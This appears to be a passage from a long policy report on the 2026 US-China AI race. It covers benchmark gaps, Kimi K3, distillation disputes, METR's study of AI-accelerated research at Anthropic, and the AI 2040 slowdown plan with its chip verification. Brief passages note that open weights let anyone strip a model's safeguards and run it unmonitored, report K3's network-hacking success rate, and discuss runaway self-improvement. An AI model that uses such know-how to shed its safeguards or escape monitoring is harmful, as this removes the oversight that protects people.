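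Published estimates differ for these reasons and because they use different tests. The table includes figures from Stanford's annual AI Index, reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), and from Bloomberg Intelligence, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The hacking estimate is from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*.

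| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, April 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7 percent |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6 percent, down from 9 percent in May |
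| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |

A percentage gap is a poor measure of how many months one model trails another. Bloomberg Intelligence called a 6 percent gap a record low three months after Stanford had reported one less than half that size, so the two clearly measure different things. Converting points into months also requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI's figures imply that closed models were gaining about two points a month, so an 8-point gap equals about four months. If they began to gain four points a month, the same gap would equal two months, though the Chinese models would be no closer in ability. The blogger thezvi, who put K3 at least four months behind and probably six, made this point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now".

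The gap widened again later in the year. Chan and Castillo reported that by mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from four American companies. In early December, Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?") by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026).

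Much of that 18-point difference comes from a change of tests. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added more realistic software engineering tasks, scientific research tasks, and questions developers could not have seen. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new tests reveal weaknesses the old ones missed, and the government results from July support this, since K3 did worst on a demanding practical task. Subtracting July's three-point gap from December's 18 would therefore greatly exaggerate how much further China fell behind in five months. Ahmed's late-November upper estimate of nine months is a better guide, and it is within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

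### Cheaper models and American prices

K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* lists it at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for Kimi K2.6, $30 for Sol and $50 for Fable. But K3 cost only 10 percent less per task than Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, because it used many more tokens. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a weaker model, cost 4 cents per task.

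Publishing the weights did not immediately make K3 cheaper either. On the day they came out, Willison (2026) found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. K3 needs a lot of hardware, and Moonshot's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Publication did allow other companies to serve customers that Moonshot could not. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it had run out of computing power.

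American companies had already begun to use Chinese models. AP (2026) gives Mozilla's chief technology officer as an example. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a Los Angeles entrepreneur who ran GLM-5.2 on his own server and found it as good as Claude for about 70 percent of his daily work. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese. Customers still spent more on American models, and Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. People seem to have used Chinese models for bulk work and paid for American ones when the task was hard.

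By the end of August OpenAI had announced price cuts of 80 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, its two cheaper models. Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, probably from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. Liu attributes these decisions to Chinese competition, which is at least partly right. The 80 percent cut would lower Luna's cost per index task from 21 cents to about 4 cents, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. That suggests OpenAI was responding more to the cheapest Chinese models than to K3.

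But American companies were also undercutting one another. SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Meta launched models in the eight days before K3, and Artificial Analysis found that the cost of near-frontier performance fell by half to two-thirds over that period. Most of the fall therefore came before anyone outside Moonshot could use K3.

### Do lower prices slow American developers?

Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, fears that American companies will be unable to justify spending billions on a frontier model if Chinese companies can copy it for free. Dubach adds in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that customers can replace a model far more easily than a database, so a developer can do little to keep them except offer better quality. On this view, cheap Chinese models take the revenue that would have paid for the next American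 training run, and the race slows down.

The opposite argument is that a shorter lead makes release more urgent. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns an extra $500 million a month until a rival matches it. A six-month lead earns $3 billion, which covers the development cost, but a three-month lead earns only $1.5 billion. By the time the model is ready, however, the developer has already spent the $2 billion. If the date when the rival catches up is fixed, each month of delay loses a sixth of the extra earnings from a six-month lead, but a third of those from a three-month lead.

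Both arguments can be right, because competition first pushes a developer to release what it has and only later makes the next model harder to finance. The push to release is easier to see in the events of 2026. Four American companies overtook K3 within two months, and in November Artificial Analysis described Google as still speeding up its releases. Rivalry among the American companies could explain most of this, since they were releasing models rapidly before K3. There is less evidence of lost revenue. Customers still spent most of their money on American models in August, which limits how much Chinese competitors can have taken.

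### How distillation works

American companies and officials argue that Chinese developers kept up partly by distilling American models. The process has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions and tasks in the areas where it wants its own model, the student, to improve.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. For coding agents the most valuable record is the whole attempt, including how the teacher found the fault, tested a repair and recovered when the repair failed.
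3. It throws out poor answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers.

Copying a capability from another model takes much less compute than discovering it. In the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, a model tries each problem 16 times and learns from the difference between its right and wrong answers. A model that solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts will fail all 16 about 85 percent of the time, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Training it first on a few thousand good examples from a teacher model can raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

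Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

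Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice is not illegal. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that teams linked to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. In September it reported a larger campaign. If each reply was 2,000 tokens long, 16 million replies at $15 per million tokens would have cost about $480,000, a trivial amount compared with the cost of a frontier model. Qi notes that Anthropic's figures come from its own investigation and that the Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed the details.

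The White House accused Moonshot of using illicitly obtained American data and banned American chips in Thailand to train K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese distillation "IP theft". McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its writing resembles Fable's. Neither observation is strong evidence of distillation. Claude's answers are widespread online, so a model could pick up the name from ordinary web pages. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days before K3's release, so there was little time to distil it on a large scale. Earlier Claude models are a more likely source than Fable.

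American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against genuine theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one reason, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

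The way distillation works favours the second view. It mostly replaces part of the later stages of training. It doesn't supply the large general model that those stages start from, or the chips needed to train it, and querying Claude would not have shown Moonshot how to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model efficiently. thezvi judged that K3 was closer to the frontier in its later training than in its initial training, as one would expect from a developer that had a good base model and used some distillation.

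K3's weak hacking results may be another sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible explanation. American companies block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would get few good examples of hacking. However, K3 would also get weak results if it had simply had little training in hacking.

The end of 2026 offers a rough test of how much distillation matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of these safeguards. A source close to the company expected the model to slip to early 2027 or later. This suggests that distillation matters a good deal, but the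 same source blamed part of the expected delay on the American rule of 19 November that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects to need 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Because both restrictions tightened within a few months, a wider gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 won't show which restriction caused it.

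Distillation also links the laggard's progress to the leader's, because a better American model gives Chinese developers better outputs to train on. This keeps the gap small but makes it hard for the laggard to overtake the leader. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. American companies can break this link by withholding their best models, as Anthropic did for two months with Mythos Preview.

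### The debate in Washington

Chow reported that American officials faced three questions after K3: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Tighter access controls conflict with the goal of foreign adoption because they give foreign customers a reason to choose other suppliers, as the Fable shutdown had shown a month earlier.

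The administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights, arguing that these would push innovation abroad. OpenAI signed even though its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei wrote that it had never called for a ban.

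McGuire recommended cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power instead, because the United States probably can't stop distillation completely. The November rule follows that approach. It makes the next Chinese model harder to build but doesn't affect K3, which American companies had been able to download since July.

### What open weights give other states

A government that downloads K3 gets a model close to the July 2026 frontier, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. The government can run the model on its own machines, keep its data in the country and retrain the model for its own language or agencies. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot also published a detailed technical report and three of its training tools, which could help a country build its own models.

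This independence is incomplete. At four bits per parameter, the format Moonshot used, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips. McGuire points out that American companies design almost all of the chips suitable for this. A country that replaces Claude with K3 therefore depends on American hardware instead of an American service. The country is still better off, because chips it already owns keep working if relations deteriorate. It also depends on China for the next version, which Moonshot could decide not to publish.

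Hostile states and criminals can also download K3's weights. AISI warns that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. K3's success rate of one in ten against a small, undefended network is low, but an attacker can try many networks many times. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare. For this attack, 111 days passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of K3's weights.

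## METR's study of Anthropic: how far models speed up work on their successors

Moonshot and its American rivals already use unreleased models to help build new ones. If each new model speeds up work on the next, this practice could change a race more than any single release. In a study published in November 2026, METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon measure, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

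### From faster researchers to faster progress

A better model helps researchers get more done, and their work produces better algorithms, which in turn produce a better model. Some of the gain is lost in this loop, so a company whose researchers work several times faster does not make progress several times faster.

Labour uplift is how much more work researchers get done with AI than without it. The safety organisation Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a company as having an uplift of 4 if it would be just as happy to swap all its AI help for staff who could work four hours for every hour that passed, in meetings as well as in coding.

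Faster researchers still have to test their ideas by training models, and they don't automatically get more chips for this. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress, by AI 2027's estimate. The rest depends on how many chips a company can buy for larger training runs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts these two limits into a simple model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic.

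Suppose labour and computing power for experiments are equally important to research on algorithms. A standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, then gives

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments),

with everything measured relative to its level without AI help. With the same chips, four times the labour only doubles the pace. With progress split evenly between algorithms and larger training runs,

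overall pace = ½ + ½ × √(labour uplift).

| Labour uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would therefore speed up overall progress by only about 15 percent, and doubling it would require making them 9 times as productive. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, and gets a range of 4 to 9 times.

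Cotra thinks Anthropic's current uplift must be even higher, perhaps 10, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Before AI helped much, the company made up for this by hiring people and adding chips. Its workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to sustain the new, faster pace of progress.

Some of a researcher's own tasks also stay slow. If AI makes coding ten times faster, but a researcher spends half their time on meetings, reading results and choosing what to try next, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time, an uplift of only 1.8. Researchers can gain more than this by doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up. For example, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they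 now try far more ideas.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, estimates uplift from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding and the rest of a researcher's work are equally important, eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Every model of uplift Kwa tried gave more than 2, though colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions, one of which is that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

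### When the loop speeds itself up

AI help can speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop of models helping to build their successors would keep accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing. This is the same as asking whether r, whose value Davidson, Erdil and Barnett dispute, is above 1.

Researchers find the easy ideas first, so the pace of progress depends on how much research a company does now compared with all the research done so far. Suppose total past research doubles and produces better models. If those models more than double the rate of research, the next doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If they less than double it, each doubling takes longer.

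With fixed chips and the square-root formula, labour has to more than quadruple for research speed to more than double. If the last doubling took 12 months and labour then rose fivefold, research would run √5 ≈ 2.24 times as fast. The next doubling needs twice as much work, so it would take 12 × 2 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 10.7 months. If labour tripled instead, it would take 13.9 months.

A company's progress can therefore double in speed while r is still below 1, for instance because a new generation of models takes over coding all at once, or because new chips keep arriving. The formula also has no upper limit, because in it enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Davidson notes that this may be wrong, since the benefits of some algorithms might appear only in very large training runs, which extra labour could not replace.

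### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more internal data than outsiders usually get. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and studied the company's records. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the records included measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

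Anthropic gave METR no compensation except free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that METR disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

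The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it, which tracks internal progress better than release dates do.

Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, which Anthropic published with a Haiku model, was about 1.7, and that a single jump at Mythos could explain the scores of the public models alone. But later unreleased models also followed the steeper trend, so a lasting change now looks more likely than a one-off jump.

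The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the analysts' choices, such as their assumption about how widely the test questions vary in difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and most fitted the data about as well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible explanation, according to METR, is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests, which would distort the comparison. METR also warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make its later progress look faster, and that few test questions remain that its newest models can't answer.

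METR judged that by October 2026 the pace at which Anthropic's models got better at well-specified tasks had probably doubled, compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, and not every member agreed with the central figure. The public index data fit the estimate but could not establish it alone, so the estimate depends heavily on evidence that METR was not allowed to publish.

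The tests cover only "well-specified" tasks, whose answers a program or an expert can check, but much of research consists of deciding which question to ask. AI systems may therefore improve quickly on these tasks without improving as quickly at the judgement they would need to do research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described "signs of life".

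### How much of the change came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part when progress first picked up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out one other explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training.

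Several other causes could explain the acceleration. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any more of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration that seemed to begin with the reasoning models of 2024, when AI agents could do much less research than they can now. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

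Staff were much surer that AI was speeding up their own work. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Under the formula, an uplift of 12 gives an overall pace of 2.2. This is close to METR's estimate, which Cotra finds encouraging. But staff answered by clicking an emoji, and METR gave the polls little weight.

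There are good reasons to distrust such answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers a trial that METR ran that year, in which experienced programmers used AI on a randomly chosen set of tasks and worked without it on the rest. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the programmers felt that it had made them faster. The result is outdated as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but it still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed.

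METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the new data were unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. The trial therefore probably missed many of the largest gains.

People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of two days works many times faster on that task, but may never have thought the chart was worth two days. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year and asked both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created.

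### The 1.7-fold effect

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses METR's two figures to estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Causes of faster progress usually multiply one another, so if progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI's effect is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. The remaining causes contribute 2 to the power 0.2, or 1.15, and the two effects multiply to give 2. Adding 80 percent of the increase to the historical pace would instead give 1.8.

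The result depends on the accuracy of the two estimates behind it. With an acceleration of 1.4, the figure METR got when it included all developers, AI's effect would be 1.3. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, it would be 1.2 and 2.4. If AI had caused only half of a doubling, its effect would be 1.4.

Under the square-root formula, an effect of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of nearly 6, about twice what Kwa estimated from the amount of code and half of what Anthropic's staff reported. Kwa's figure covers only coding agents in the second quarter of 2026, so it could be right for that quarter but too low for October. An uplift of 2.8 would give an overall effect of 1.3, slightly above the 20 percent that Todd estimated for the period when Mythos appeared.

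The AI Futures Project was surprised by its own result, because in August Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had put the probability of an effect of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4 percent. The team responded by moving its forecasts earlier, and it places the new estimate five months ahead of AI 2027. The low probability is also some reason to doubt the measurement, particularly since its inputs are a wide range and a guess. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

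Davidson considers the study strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate on its own. A fairly small rise in the index brought a large rise in labour, which strengthens the feedback loop. Davidson argues that if labour has already doubled the pace of progress, scarce computing power cannot be as tight a limit as some economists thought, though it could become one later. METR foresaw no obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of possible obstacles is among the material Anthropic removed.

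### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can partly check the index figures, but they must rely on METR for the 80 percent figure.

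Anthropic's stated reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The reason is plausible, since a list of the methods that sped up Anthropic's research would be very useful to a rival. It also suits a company that would rather not have outsiders question its figures.

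Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Access mattered because the public statement, though accurate, would have led few readers to guess how close the estimate was to 2.

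The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The matching factors make this seem more certain than it is, because METR compared current progress with the average over a 19-month period that may have been slow, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace.

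In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part of the study midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The figure would have helped show whether a leading developer uses any of its extra speed to work on safety, as advocates of a comfortable American lead hope.

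### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of these tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

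The agents improved quickly, especially on longer tasks. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the mix may have changed. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now trust agents with harder work, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this progress as a "jagged frontier". Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A project that needs both kinds of work will still need people for the second. If an agent had an independent 46 percent chance of succeeding at each of four ordinary tasks, it would complete all four only about 4 percent of the time.

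OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), expected overall progress to lag behind these figures because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The agents' success rates are good evidence that labour uplift is growing, but they don't measure how much faster the models are improving.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to an October 2026 article in Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and investment rather than AI research assistance.

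This is the best evidence against a general acceleration, because Google DeepMind also has strong models, skilled staff and many chips. Anthropic may have found a better way to use AI in research, or its slow earlier period may explain part of the difference. The two companies also use different indexes. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The October index is better evidence than this remark. He could have meant that things had changed within weeks, but he could also have been using the term loosely, since AI that writes most of a lab's code does help to build its successors.

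The newest measurement concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. In late November OpenAI published the loss of its successive base models on the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

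The sevenfold figure does not mean that research is seven times faster, because larger training runs and better data also reduce loss, and nobody has worked out how much of the figure is due to AI assistance. But the result makes it harder to dismiss METR's study as a quirk of Anthropic's index, since it comes from a different company, uses a different kind of measurement, and concerns a stage of training where models get no practice at passing tests.

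### Does internal use widen a country's lead?

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and a model that it keeps internal speeds up its work to 1.7 times the old pace, while the Chinese developer continues at the old pace. After a year, the American developer has done 20.4 months' worth of work at the old pace, and the Chinese developer has done 12. The lead has grown from 6 months' worth of work to 14.4.

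The usual measure of the gap would miss much of this. At the end of that year, the Chinese company's model would match the one its rival had 8.5 months earlier, so the measured gap would rise only from 6 months to 8.5. If both companies had sped up to 1.7 times their original speed, the Chinese company would still be 6 months' worth of work behind, but the measured gap would shrink to 3.5 months.

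Most estimates of the real gap in late 2026 were between 6 and 9 months, close to the average since 2023. If American developers had doubled their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs the same, the gap should have been clearly growing by then. Chinese developers have therefore probably sped up too, or the American acceleration is too recent to show. The acceleration could also be hidden in models that outsiders have not tested. The estimates are too rough to tell which explanation is right.

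Releases help rivals keep up because a released model can do research for anyone who can use it. Chinese developers can use K3 to develop its successors without anyone's permission, and the thousands of accounts that Anthropic traced to Chinese companies suggest that they can use some American models too. But they get this help later. Anthropic's staff had used an early Mythos for 15 weeks before the public got Fable, and a delay of that length sets a rival back further when the leader's research is moving faster.

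Chips also limit how much a rival gains from the same model. Running agents all day is expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers consumed up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. Experiments need chips as well. In the square-root formula, a developer with the same labour but a sixth of the computing power does algorithmic research about 41 percent as fast (√(1/6)). Rhodium Group estimated the American advantage at about six to one, although that compares countries rather than companies. A laggard can make up some of the difference by copying, because the leader has already shown that the problems are solvable.

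Theft becomes more valuable as the leader speeds up. In the example, a Chinese company that stole everything at the start would gain 6 months' worth of work, while one that waited a year would gain 14.4 months' worth. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. With the recipe, the thief would have the leader's better algorithms but would still have to train a model. With the weights, it could use the AI for research immediately, but could run only as many copies as its chips allowed. Either way, the leader would still have more computing power and could begin to pull ahead again.

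Anthropic's redactions to METR's study may hide the company's methods from rivals, but the main conclusion is public. A Chinese official can now read that a leading American company is probably improving its models twice as fast as before, with help from models that nobody outside the company can use. The official is even less able to check this than American readers are, and may decide it is safer to assume the claim is true.

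## AI 2040 and the attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had written AI 2027, published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. Over the next five months, employees and chief executives of AI companies also called for a slower pace, and Anthropic postponed training its next model.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a proposal called Plan A, but its six authors don't expect governments to adopt it. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. They do claim to predict what would follow if governments tried it. Astral Codex Ten explains that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it benefits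 from doing so.

### What Plan A recommends

Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this scenario. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo describes four principles behind the agreement:

- Countries ban rapid self-improvement by automated AI research, so that progress continues at a more ordinary pace.
- Developers publish how they train their models and what happens in their research computing centres. Customers' conversations stay private.
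- Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, which follows largely from the first two principles.
- If the deal fails, the parties destroy the computing centres built since it began.

The agreement starts with a pause in all training, during which companies can still run their finished models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI is roughly as good as the best human experts. They then set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend. If the problem remains unsolved, the pause can continue past 2040.

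This is slow only compared with the alternative. By 2036–37 the economy is expanding so fast that governments cap growth at one doubling a year, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend" funded by that growth.

The date of the deal may be optimistic. In the late July interview, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the fictional governments reach the deal.

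### How each side checks the other

Plan A assumes that neither government trusts the other. Inspectors from both countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design these chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and many of the rest can be traced through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

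Both countries move those chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the equipment at less than $10 billion, with later installations adding 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of a new data centre. Nobody can deploy the equipment yet, and Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to develop. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on, so countries would give up much less by signing a treaty.

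Many restricted chips reached China despite American export controls, which is a reason to doubt the 98.5 percent figure. Inspectors working inside China with its government's consent would have a much easier task, but they would start with incomplete records.

### Hidden projects

The remaining 1.5 percent of chips could power a secret programme. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029 and uses about half of that for AI research, so the hidden project has about a two-hundredth of the computing power that everyone else uses for research. Under the square-root formula that Cotra used for Anthropic, a team with the same labour and a two-hundredth of the chips would do algorithmic research about 7 percent as fast. The AI Futures Project calculates that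 such a project would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement.

But the hidden team would not have to do all its own research, because Plan A requires everyone else to publish theirs. To limit how much this helps, regulators steer companies towards progress that comes from training runs too large for a small project, and towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks. Companies also keep their models' weights secret. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the reason for this: on the scenario's default path, only two months separate expert-level AI from superintelligence, so a hidden project that downloaded an expert-level model could soon reach superintelligence. Plan A would make an open-weight release like Kimi K3 illegal once models became capable enough.

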